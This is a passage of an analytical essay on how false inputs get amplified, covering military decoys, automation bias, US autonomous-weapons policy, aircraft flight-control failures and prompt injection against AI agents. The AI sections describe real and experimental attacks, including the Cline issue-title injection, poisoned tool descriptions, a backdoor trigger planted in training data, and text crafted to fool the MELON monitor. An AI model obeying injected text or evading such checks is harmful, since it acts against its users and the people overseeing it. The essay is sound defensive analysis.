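In June 1982, Israel sent drones as decoys towards Syrian anti-aircraft batteries in Lebanon's Bekaa Valley, and the Syrians switched on their radars and fired at the drones. Israeli forces then located and destroyed most of the batteries within hours. People operated the Syrian batteries, so decoys can work against a target that isn't fully automatic, as long as its response is predictable.

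Suppose a battery has 20 interceptors that never miss, so it can destroy all ten missiles fired at it. If the attacker adds 30 decoys that the battery cannot tell apart from the missiles, the battery will on average use 15 interceptors on decoys and five on missiles, and five missiles will get through.

An operator who could recognise decoys would solve the problem only if there were time to check every object. If each check takes 20 seconds and the missiles arrive in two minutes, the operator can examine only six of the 40 objects. Decoys therefore use up human attention as well as ammunition. Holding fire until someone has checked each object would save interceptors but let many missiles through.

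The defender can also limit its response, for example by switching radars on only briefly or firing only at objects on course to hit something valuable. These limits make the response less useful to an attacker, but ignoring some objects gives the attacker a reason to make real missiles look like those objects.

An autonomous weapon that has lost contact with its operators is especially vulnerable to decoys because nobody can redirect it if it targets a dummy vehicle. According to Just Security, Ukrainian intelligence says that the V2U, a Russian munition deployed in February 2025, can find and attack targets without a radio link. A strike on a dummy in an empty field would do little harm, but the munition could kill civilians if it mistook their vehicle for a military one.

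### Experiments on automation bias

The operator in the Tornado shootdown could have refused to fire but did not. The unquestioning trust that the Army's investigators criticised is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine reports without checking it. One accident cannot show how common this bias is, so researchers have tested it in experiments.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, and could change their answers after advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most.

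This pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could make some operators worse at checking it, because they may gain confidence before they understand how the system fails. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own ability also affected their answers, so a single figure for how much people trust AI would mislead weapon designers.

Later that year, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues published *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. In two experiments, participants judged from images whether targets were enemies or civilians and decided whether to kill them. A robot then gave its opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially.

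Invented numbers show how much harm such deference can do. Suppose that a person is right 70% of the time, and that random advice contradicts half of their answers. If they give way in 60% of those disagreements, they abandon 21% of all their answers when they were right and only 9% when they were wrong:

70% − 21% + 9% = 58%

The person would have done better without the advice. A military system that is usually reliable may give advice little better than random when an enemy has designed the input to deceive it, and by then its operators will have learned to trust it.

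Neither study tested military crews at work. Trained operators may know their system's weaknesses, and people in an experiment know that nobody will die. But real operators face pressures that an experiment lacks. If the Tornado had been a missile, as the Patriot system indicated, it would have been heading for a radar like the battery's own. The experiments are good evidence that people often defer to a machine's advice, but we can't reliably estimate from them how often a particular crew would.

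### When a human check helps

During the Kosovo war in 1999, the air operations centre gave the crew of an American F-15E coordinates for a mobile Serbian radar, and the crew launched a missile at them. The weapons officer, who steered the missile using an infrared picture from its nose, had 12 seconds to notice any mistake. As the missile approached, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. Scharre reports that a later review of the recording found a Serbian Orthodox church and no identifiable radar.

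The officer had less time than many plans for human control assume. But the picture came from a different source than the coordinates, so it could show that they were wrong. The officer was also watching one missile, controlled it directly and could call off the attack without permission. The operator in the Tornado incident had authority to refuse too, but the classification and the failed identification came from the same system. The operator in the F/A-18 incident also had authority, but did not understand what bringing the battery to "ready" would do.

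An operator also provides little protection if the system proposes targets faster than the operator can examine them. If the operator can examine three a minute and the system proposes thirty, the other 27 will go through unexamined or wait too long. Adding an approval button for each target would record a human decision but wouldn't give the operator more time to make it.

Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, made a similar argument to a congressional commission in September 2026: "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She said that people making the final decision often lack the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports that she cited the war in Ukraine, where AI had cut decision times from hours to minutes.

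A few minutes can still be enough to examine a strike, but the problem is greater if commanders use the time saved to approve more strikes instead of examining each one more carefully. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who also testified, urged lawmakers to consider how a system fails and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards, as well as how autonomous it is.

An operator who can reject false alarms can also reject real ones. Suppose that out of 100 alarms, 90 are real attacks and ten are errors. An operator who rejects eight of the errors but also nine of the real attacks improves the decisions only if a mistaken launch is worse than a missed attack. That is likely if the mistake would start a war, but unlikely if the target is a missile about to hit a crowded ship.

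### The American rule on autonomous weapons

The US Department of Defense regulates these weapons through Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon may attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected.

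The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in the original 2012 version. Senior officials must review a proposed autonomous weapon unless it qualifies for an exemption. Defences that protect crewed ships and bases from sudden or massed attacks can qualify if an operator supervises them.

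The directive requires testing to give confidence that a weapon will work against opponents who adapt to it, and that it will complete its attacks within the time, area and other limits its commander intended. If the weapon cannot stay within those limits, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. If it has also lost contact with the operator, it must end the attack. The directive calls for designs that reduce the chance and the consequences of failures, including those that lead to unintended attacks or loss of control.

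An autonomous weapon that loses radio contact may continue its mission within its limits, because its commander authorised it to act independently. A semi-autonomous weapon that loses contact may still attack a target that a person has already selected, but may not choose a new one. The 2012 version explicitly stated the rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles.

Just Security describes a case in which a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of enemy tanks, but the formation scatters before the drones arrive. The directive's definitions do not make clear whether the drones may search for the individual tanks or whether that would count as choosing new targets. An enemy could exploit this uncertainty by placing decoys where the tanks used to be.

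These requirements would have addressed parts of both Patriot accidents. The directive requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear feedback on the system's status, and the operator in the F/A-18 accident lacked that understanding. But a design rule cannot make an operator doubt a definite classification, and the operator in the Tornado accident formally exercised the judgement that such a rule protects. The American government has deliberately not given "appropriate" a fixed meaning, because it says the right level of human judgement depends on the situation. This is reasonable for weapons as different as a ship's gun and a roaming drone, but it makes it hard for anyone outside the military to tell when a commander has broken the rule.

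A 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. In mid-September, Military Times still cited the 2023 version as the rule in force. Congress has considered setting limits in law, which the Pentagon could not revise by itself. In June 2026, Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep human authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). Committee approval does not make the provision law.

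The Pentagon is expanding its use of these weapons. It plans to bring its scattered drone programmes together under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which it wants to begin operating by 1 October 2027, according to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

It is less certain how well the Pentagon will detect failures in service. Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office, surveyed officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment. Ten projects are too few to represent the programme, and some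 were at an early stage. But a weapon that nobody monitors can repeat an error for longer. In 2003, the Army put its Patriots on standby because people noticed the first shootdown.

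## Do AI agents that reason before acting amplify less?

The operator who approved the Patriot launch against the Tornado had almost nothing to check the computer's classification against. An AI agent seems better placed because it can write out its reasoning before it acts, compare a message with other information, and decline a request that makes no sense. In several experiments, more reasoning made attacks fail more often. But reasoning does not limit the harm when an attack succeeds, and it is a poor check on a false report if all the agent's information comes from the attacker.

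### How prompt injection changes the goal

In prompt injection, an attacker puts text into something an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a jailbreak, in which users try to get round the rules set by a model's developer. In prompt injection, the user is usually the victim. The attacker may want the agent to reveal private data, delete files or send emails the user never authorised.

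In a survey of agents that operate computers, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, describe how such an agent chooses what to do. In simplified form,

next action = π(history, observation, goal, constraints)

where π stands for the agent's way of choosing. A spoofed sensor changes only the observation. The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian was still working towards its original goal of not hitting anyone. An injected instruction also arrives as part of the observation, but it can replace the goal, because a language model receives both its user's request and the web page it is reading as text.

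An attacker can cause many more kinds of harm through an agent than through a smoke detector. A false reading from the detector can only set off whatever is connected to it, but a false instruction to an agent that can send email, run code and spend money may lead to any of those actions. Chen and colleagues point out that a chatbot's mistake often remains text, while the same mistake by an agent with access to real software can delete a file or transfer money.

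Injected text can also mislead an agent without giving it orders. For example, a forged notice that a supplier has changed its bank account doesn't change the agent's goal of paying the supplier. It gives the agent a false fact, much as a spoofed sensor does. Reasoning does not protect equally well against false orders and false facts.

### From an issue title to a software release

Cline is an open-source programming assistant. Its makers say it has been installed 5 million times. On 21 December 2025, they added an AI agent to sort new issues, which are bug reports and requests that anyone with an account can post on the code-hosting site GitHub. Every new issue started the agent, which used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5. The agent could search the web, edit files and run commands on a temporary machine.

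The security researcher Adnan Khan described the weakness in *Clinejection*. The software copied each issue's title straight into the agent's instructions, so a stranger could use the title to give the agent orders. Khan tested this on a copy of the project, using a title that looked like an error message and contained an instruction to install a certain package before continuing. The agent installed the package in every test. Installing it automatically ran a program inside it, which the agent had no chance to inspect.

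That program could not have changed Cline's code directly. But the agent's machine shared a store of reusable files with the job that builds Cline's nightly test release. An attacker could replace files in the store, and the nightly job would then load them and run the attacker's code. That job held publishing credentials that also worked for Cline's main releases.

Only the first step of this chain involved a language model. The package installer, the file store and the nightly job all followed fixed rules, so after the agent ran the first command, further reasoning could not have stopped the rest.

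Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026 and published it on 9 February, after several failed attempts to reach the company. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes. According to the company's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), staff then replaced the exposed credentials but deleted the wrong one for npm, a public library of software packages, so the exposed one stayed valid. On 17 February someone used it to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. The unauthorised version was available for about eight hours.

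The security firm StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of that version, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. The number of affected computers may be lower, because one computer can download a package repeatedly. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security firm, told The Hacker News (2026) that the overall impact was low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service.

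The agent's flaw is the most likely explanation for the stolen credential, but according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, the exact method of the theft has not been publicly confirmed. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February. He calls the issue-sorting agent "the most obvious path", but he reproduced only the first step.

If that explanation is right, a few lines of text led to thousands of downloads of unauthorised software. The credential still worked eight days after Cline had removed the agent. The harm could have been far greater, because until 9 February the nightly job also held credentials for Cline's editor extension. A malicious update to the extension would have run on every computer set to install updates automatically.

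Cline's agent reacted mechanically to new issues because nothing in its design made it consider whether the people who posted them had any right to give it orders. Rizwan concludes that letting such an agent run commands is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". As a remedy, Cline will give any future agent of this kind read access but won't let it run commands.

### Spread from one agent to another

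Agents that exchange messages can also pass an attack on. In 2024 Gu and others treated this as an infection in *Agent Smith*, in which a single manipulated image spreads among agents that talk in pairs. A simple model of this kind tracks the share of agents infected, *i*, from one round of conversation to the next:

next *i* = *i* + *b* × *i* × (1 − *i*) − *r* × *i*

Here *b* is the average number of agents that one infected agent would infect in a round if all the others were healthy, and *r* is the share of infected agents that recover in each round. While few agents are infected, their number is multiplied by about 1 + *b* − *r* each round. This factor is the loop gain. If *b* is 0.5 and *r* is 0.1, the gain is 1.4, and the number of infected agents grows about 29-fold in ten rounds and eventually levels off at 80% of all agents. If *r* is larger than *b*, the infection dies out, even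 if no agent is immune.

The model assumes that agents meet at random. In many real designs, they pass messages along fixed routes, so which agent an attacker reaches matters more. In the simulated finance service that the HARP researchers tested, for example, a false risk rating affected several other agents' decisions.

*FuncPoison* (Long and Li, 2025) describes attacks on two research systems in which several language-model agents plan a car's path. In one of them, AgentDriver, a perception agent picks software tools from a shared library by reading their short descriptions. Long and Li added a malicious tool whose description contained text that looked like a correctly written request for it. This made the perception agent likely to choose the tool, whose false results then misled the other agents. The attacks succeeded more than 86% of the time, even against defences such as stricter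 instructions.

AgentDriver includes a reasoning agent, which combines the perception agent's results with those of a memory agent and sends its output to the planner. The planner also gets the perception results directly. When those results are false, the planner may seem to have two sources that agree, but both depend on the same error, so the reasoning agent adds no independent evidence.

An attacker would need to alter the tool library, which is usually harder than posting an issue on a public website. *Agent Smith* and *FuncPoison* also both used experimental systems, so they show how an attack can spread between agents but not how often this happens in commercial use.

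### Fast models that answer without explaining

Some applications now make routine decisions without written reasoning. TypeSafe's model Jev takes a text, a question and a list of permitted answers, and returns one of the answers with a probability. It can choose which team should handle a complaint, answer yes or no, or place something on a scale. TypeSafe calls it a "System One" model, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for quick, intuitive judgement. A typical request takes about a quarter of a second.

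dos Santos (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, argues that this design prevents certain errors. The model cannot invent a category or return a malformed answer. If an application asks several questions at once, the model answers each independently, so a mistake in one answer does not influence the next. This also seems to close one route of attack, because a model that can only return "billing", "technical" or "delivery" cannot write a malicious command or hide an instruction in its answer.

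An attacker can still influence which permitted answer the model gives. If a bank asks such a model whether to approve a $25,000 transfer and acts on the reply, the attacker only has to make it wrongly answer "yes".

The probability that comes with the answer is a limited safeguard. Developers train these models to be calibrated, so that events they rate at 70% happen about 70% of the time. The open-source model Laya learns this by minimising the Brier score, the average of

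(*p* − *o*)²

where *p* is the predicted probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. For an event that happens 70% of the time, always predicting 0.7 gives an average penalty of 0.21, while always predicting 1 gives 0.30, so the honest figure wins. However, the model learns its calibration from a particular mix of cases. An attacker can choose the cases in which it is confidently wrong.

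In *Hidden Risks of Jev*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how easily added text could change Jev's answers. They used three tasks with 200 cases each: choosing a support team, deciding whether a customer wanted to cancel a subscription, and rating the severity of a fault. Without an attack, Jev answered every case correctly. The table shows how often each type of added text produced the answer the attacker wanted.

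| Added text | Support team | Cancellation | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore the context | 96.5% | 100% | 47.0% |
| Pretence that the task is finished | 2.5% | 88.5% | 18.8% |
| Claim to a false role | 93.5% | 0% | 86.7% |
| Persuasive appeal | 59.3% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Claim that the context is wrong or outdated, plus invented facts | 100% | 100% | 97.2% |
| One optimised passage added to every case | 100% | 100% | 97.0% |

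Wang and colleagues designed the last two attacks for Jev, but without any feedback from it. The older attacks were unpredictable, and all but the order to ignore the context failed almost completely on at least one task. That order succeeded in 47% of cases on the severity task, but this figure understates its effect. Jev answered correctly in only 5.5% of all cases on that task, and in almost half it gave a wrong answer that the attacker had not asked for.

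Some of the attack's success may come from how the test defines a correct answer. If the added text says the earlier information is out of date and the customer now wants to cancel, a human clerk might also answer yes. The attack is more serious if an application holds trusted records, such as a bank's fraud warnings, and the added text makes the model ignore them. The experiment also compared Jev only with NanoJev, a much smaller open model, so it does not show whether a model that reasons at length would have resisted better.

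Wang and colleagues also planted a hidden trigger in NanoJev by corrupting a small part of its training data. When the corrupted examples equaled 5% of the clean training set in number, adding a particular word or name to a support request made NanoJev choose the attacker's answer 76% to 98% of the time. It still answered at least 92% of ordinary cases correctly, so a company that downloaded such a model and tested it only on ordinary requests would have little reason to suspect it.

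### Experiments with longer reasoning

The best evidence that reasoning helps comes from an OpenAI study. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked the company's models o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much computation the models used to reason before answering. The researchers did not train the models to resist the attacks or tell them what to expect.

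In one test, a model had to answer a question using a web page that contained the correct answer. An attacker had added instructions to reply with "COMPROMISED" instead. In most settings, the attack's success rate fell to zero as the model reasoned longer. The researchers saw the same pattern in arithmetic problems where an attacker tried to make the model give a wrong answer.

People also found o1-preview harder to manipulate when it reasoned more. Forty testers tried to make it break its rules on harmful content, without knowing how much reasoning it was using. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between all took about 16, so the improvement was not steady. The testers succeeded at every level.

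Longer reasoning helped little when the rules were ambiguous. An attacker could rephrase a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke a rule, and more reasoning did not settle whether it did. Some attacks made a model reason less, and these worked much better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where a model reasoned longest than in cases with reasoning of typical length. Zaremba and colleagues suggest that the models had become stuck in unproductive loops. The extra length may not itself be the cause, since difficult cases might lead to both long reasoning and failure.

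According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model can respond safely only if it distinguishes data from instructions, there are rules about what it may do, it knows those rules, and it applies them correctly to unfamiliar cases. Their experiments provide evidence that reasoning helps with the last condition, but not with the other three. In the arithmetic tests, for example, the model had been told exactly which part of the text to ignore, whereas Cline's agent received a stranger's issue title inside its own instructions.

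Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models also become harder to attack when they reason longer. But if attackers could see the written reasoning, models became easier to attack the longer they reasoned. Even when the reasoning was hidden, models that used tools while they reasoned could still be vulnerable.

### Attackers who adapt

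A defence can look strong because its designers tested it only against old attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of the defences. When they adapted their attacks to each defence, Nasr and colleagues raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

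Two of the defences emphasise the user's request, either by marking the trusted text or by repeating the request after the untrusted material. A fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search that kept revising its attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. One successful attack presented the malicious task as something the agent had to do before the user's request. The title that fooled Cline's agent worked the same way. An agent that reasons carefully about how to complete its task may still accept a false prerequisite, because it appears to serve the user's goal.

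Another defence, MELON, runs the model twice. The first run carries out the user's request, and the second only summarises the material that the agent's tools returned. If both runs attempt the same action, MELON attributes the action to the material rather than the user. The automated search defeated this defence 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how it worked. When the attacker did know, the search found text that instructed the model to behave innocently if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

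None of the 12 defences gave a model more time to think, so these results don't test reasoning. The automated attackers also had large computing budgets and sometimes saw a detector's confidence score, which a real attacker might not see. But the researchers also held a competition with more than 500 participants, who had limited information about the systems. On a selected set of tests, the participants together broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

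### Results from newer models

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's test results, shows that the success of prompt injection can depend heavily on where an agent works. According to VentureBeat, all 200 attempts failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface with extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6% without those safeguards and 57.1% with them.

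With an independent 17.8% chance of success on each attempt, an attacker would almost certainly have succeeded within 200 attempts. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that some situations resisted every attempt while others were easy to exploit. An attack can therefore work nearly every time in some situations even if its average success rate is much lower.

Claude Opus 5 did much better in July 2026. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes its system card, which gives these success rates for attackers who may try up to 15 times:

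| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and its predecessor had nearly equal figures, so a newer model may be hardly any safer. On a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. That is low for one user, but an attacker can send the same message to many agents. If 100,000 agents read it and each independently had a 0.2% chance of obeying, about 200 would obey.

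The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 tests of the model as a browser agent. The result is strong but weaker than the headline suggests, because if attacks really worked 2% of the time, there would still be about a 7% chance that none would succeed in 129 independent tests. The article also reports that OpenAI said the previous December that prompt injection might never be fully solved.

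Better models are clearly harder to attack, but these comparisons do not isolate reasoning, because the models also differ in their training and safeguards. An unofficial summary of another Anthropic card, *Prompt Injection Robustness*, compares two levels of reasoning within the same model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 operated a computer, attacks succeeded 12.0% of the time with extended reasoning and 14.4% with standard reasoning. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 0.43% and 0.39%, respectively. The difference between the two models was far larger than the effect of longer reasoning. The summary contains inconsistent figures for another test, so this evidence is only tentative.

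### When reasoning has nothing new to work with

The odds formula from Petrov's case helps explain why reasoning can stop some attacks and not others. Suppose an agent pays a company's bills and receives a message that a supplier has changed its bank account. In any given month, the odds of a real change are 1 to 99. If such a message is 1,000 times more likely when the account has changed than when it hasn't, the message raises the odds to about 10 to 1, and the agent should probably believe it.

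If an attacker can send the same message at any time, the message may be equally likely whether or not the account has changed, so the odds stay at 1 to 99. Reasoning can help the agent recognise that the message is weak evidence, especially if the sender's address looks wrong or the message conflicts with the supplier's contract. But reasoning cannot reveal whether the account has changed. The agent needs information the attacker does not control, which it could get by calling a telephone number already on file.

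Zaremba and colleagues found that a version of o1 that can process images classified them more accurately when it reasoned for longer, including images altered to deceive such models. In *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), Claude classified images from descriptions written by another, easily deceived model, and more reasoning did not make its answers more resistant to the attack. Claude could reconsider the false description but lacked the details that might have corrected it. Even though o1 could see the images, it remained far less accurate on altered images than on ordinary ones.

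An agent can look for more evidence, which a fixed rule usually cannot do. But each web page or file it consults may contain another injection. Searching helps most if the agent goes to a source the attacker could not have prepared.

Even when reasoning prevents most attacks, it may not reduce total harm. Suppose one agent obeys 20% of malicious messages and can spend $1,000 before anyone stops it, so each message costs its owner $200 on average. An agent that reasons before acting obeys only 2% of them, but its owner trusts it with $100,000. Each message then costs $2,000 on average, ten times as much, and each successful attack can cost a hundred times as much.

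## Which design choices limit the amplification, and what do they cost?

A designer can make a system less likely to act on a false input, and can also limit what the system does when it acts on one. Boeing did both when it redesigned part of the flight-control software of its 737 MAX airliner, after two crashes in which the software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a single faulty sensor each time.

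### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. In some unusual manoeuvres, such as an approach to a stall, the engines make the control column feel lighter than American rules allow, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the air) becomes too high, MCAS moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. This makes the column feel heavier to a pilot who is pulling it back.

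A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The flights lasted about twelve and six minutes, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022). An FAA review (2020) found that false data from a single angle-of-attack sensor had activated MCAS. On the Lion Air aircraft, someone had miscalibrated the sensor during an earlier repair, and nobody had noticed.

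Pilots could interrupt MCAS with the switches that adjust the stabiliser. But releasing the switches reset MCAS, which pushed the nose down again five seconds later if the reading was still high. Each command started from the stabiliser's current position, so repeated commands could move it too far for the crew to counter by pulling on the column.

Boeing at first defended the use of one sensor. AVweb's *Boeing Confirms 737 MAX Software Changes, Defends Design* reports its argument that trained pilots could recover quickly from a failure by following standard procedures. The FAA later required a design in which safe flight does not depend on how quickly the crew responds. The main changes to MCAS each reduce a different part of the problem:

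| Change | What it reduces |
|---|---|
| MCAS cannot move the stabiliser farther than pilots can counter with the column alone | Authority |
| MCAS acts only once each time the angle becomes too high | Repetition |
| MCAS moves the stabiliser back when the angle falls | Duration |
| Two sensors must agree to within 5.5 degrees | False triggers |
| MCAS resets only when the angle is well below the trigger level | Switching on and off near the threshold |
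| Two flight computers check each other's stabiliser commands | Errors in one computer |

### Smaller actions

A limit on authority still works when every check on the input has failed. For example, if the aircraft detects an electrical fault in one sensor, the redesigned MCAS continues to run on the other alone. A false reading from that sensor could then activate MCAS, but only for one command, which moves the stabiliser by at most 2.5 degrees. The FAA considers a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable.

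The software also compares the stabiliser's position with its position when MCAS first acted. If the difference reaches a set limit, MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight, even if the pilots notice nothing and press nothing.

A real emergency may need a larger action than such a limit allows. A water plant whose controller can close a valve only halfway is safer from false commands but may not be able to stop a real leak. An attacker can also stay within the limit and repeat the action many times. If reaching the limit switches the system off, as it does with MCAS, the attacker may reach the limit deliberately to remove the protection.

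### Caps and budgets

A system that can repeat an action needs a limit on the total as well as on each action. The old MCAS could activate again after every correction by the pilots. The new one can't reactivate until the measured angle of attack returns to a low value, so a sensor stuck at a high reading can trigger it only once.

When many copies of a program share a task, they should usually share one budget. A thousand AI agents that may each spend $1,000 a day can together lose $1 million a day to the same false message. A shared budget of $20,000 would stop that loss early, but one compromised agent could then use up the money the others need.

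An attacker can exhaust a budget, much as decoys use up an air-defence battery's interceptors. Suppose a security tool is limited to investigating 100 alerts a day, and an attacker adds 900 false alerts to 100 real ones. If the tool chooses at random, it will investigate only about ten of the real ones. Without a budget, however, the attacker could keep the tool working indefinitely.

Computing time also needs a limit. Anderson and Shumailov, in *Situational Awareness and Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe inputs that an attacker designs to take as long as possible to process. These inputs slow simple image classifiers by perhaps 20%, but they can slow complex language systems by factors of hundreds or even thousands. Anderson and Shumailov suggest either designing for the worst case or setting a hard limit on the time and energy spent on any input. The designer must then decide what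 happens to an input that exceeds the limit. If a spam filter delivers messages that it has not finished checking, an attacker can get a message through by making it slow to check.

### Expiry and reversible actions

In the firewall example, shortening each block from 24 hours to ten minutes forced the attacker to send 144 times as many packets to do the same harm. Expiry limits the harm from a brief false input but does much less against one that persists. The redesigned MCAS returns the stabiliser to its earlier position when the angle of attack falls. If a miscalibrated sensor always read too high, the reported angle might never fall, and the stabiliser would stay where MCAS had put it.

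Another way to limit duration is to take reversible actions first. A bank can hold a suspicious payment before cancelling it, and an email system can move a message to a separate folder before deleting it. A hosting company that receives complaints about a customer can limit the customer's outgoing traffic while it investigates, instead of closing the account.

These measures give a real attacker more time or another chance. A blocked intruder can wait for the block to expire. Some designers therefore make each new block longer than the last, but someone who can forge the trigger can then forge several offences in a row and get an innocent user blocked for a long time. A longer block should therefore require better evidence than repeats of the same trigger.

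### Signals that carry proof of origin

With a digital signature, the sender uses a secret key to attach a code to each message. The receiver can check the code but cannot produce one. Someone without the key cannot forge a valid message, however well they imitate its content.

Unlike ordinary civilian GPS signals, the civilian signals from Europe's Galileo satellites now carry codes that authenticate their navigation data. The codes make false data much harder to forge, but they do not by themselves prove that a signal came straight from the satellite. A receiver calculates its distance from each satellite from the signal's travel time. If an attacker records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it one microsecond late, the code is still valid, but the satellite seems to be 300 metres farther away.

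A receiver that accepts only authenticated signals cannot determine its position when an attacker jams them. A less strict receiver would keep working with its remaining signals but could be spoofed. Authentication also doesn't establish whether an authorised sender's message is true. In the traffic signal system in Arizona and California, certificates confirmed which car had sent a message but not where the car was.

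Spoofing can also be detected without proof of a signal's origin. In 2026 Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, announced a portable detector that works in moving lorries. According to Help Net Security's *Researchers develop tool to expose GPS signal spoofing in transit networks*, it works even if the attacker replaces only some of the satellite signals or makes the false ones exactly as strong as the real ones. The project's leader, Austin Albright, explains that the owner of a jammed tracker can at least see that something is wrong, while a spoofed tracker appears to work normally. The announcement doesn't give rates for missed attacks or false alarms, which an operator would need before letting the detector stop a lorry automatically.

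### Independent sources

A system can also compare several measurements of the same thing. Suppose that three sensors each give a false alarm 1% of the time, independently, and that the system acts only when at least two agree. The chance of a false action is then

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

If each sensor also misses 1% of real dangers, the system misses about 0.03% of them. A majority vote reduces both kinds of error, but it requires a third sensor, and the reduction depends on the sensors not sharing a fault.

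The 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, too few for a majority vote. Instead, the software checks whether they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. Boeing based this threshold on the sensors' tolerances and on normal differences in airflow between the two sides of the aircraft. A lower threshold would cause more needless shutdowns, while a higher one would give a faulty sensor more influence.

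When the two readings agree closely enough, the software outputs the median of those readings and its previous output. If one reading jumps between 0 and 5 degrees while the other stays at 2, and the previous output was 2, the output remains 2. This removes small oscillations without identifying the faulty sensor. It does not help if both sensors are wrong in the same direction, so the limit on authority is still needed.

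Comparing independent systems also creates false alarms. During test flights of the new software, a warning light came on because the two flight computers had received slightly different input data, and Boeing had to revise the software again. Such checks can cause much more disruption in AI systems. In the HARP experiment, adding a checking model made the simulated finance service mishandle a third of legitimate requests.

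### Qantas flight 72: when a filter makes an exception

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending brief, incorrect values, or spikes. The unit reported the aircraft's speed, angle of attack and other measurements to the flight computers. Two minutes later, the computers abruptly pushed the nose down. The captain pulled back on his control stick, with no effect for about two seconds. This dive threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. A second, weaker dive followed less than three minutes later. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's accident report, *In-flight upset* (2011).

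The computers had a filter against such errors. They normally used the average of the angles reported by units 1 and 2. If either angle differed too much from the middle value of all three, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If the difference lasted more than a second, they stopped using that unit for the rest of the flight.

The filter failed when two short spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. The first was too short for the computers to reject the unit, but it started the 1.2-second wait. When the wait ended, the computers accepted the next readings without checking them, and by then the second spike had begun. Airbus's simulations of the first dive used a true angle of 2.3 degrees and a false one of 50.6 degrees, which gave an average of

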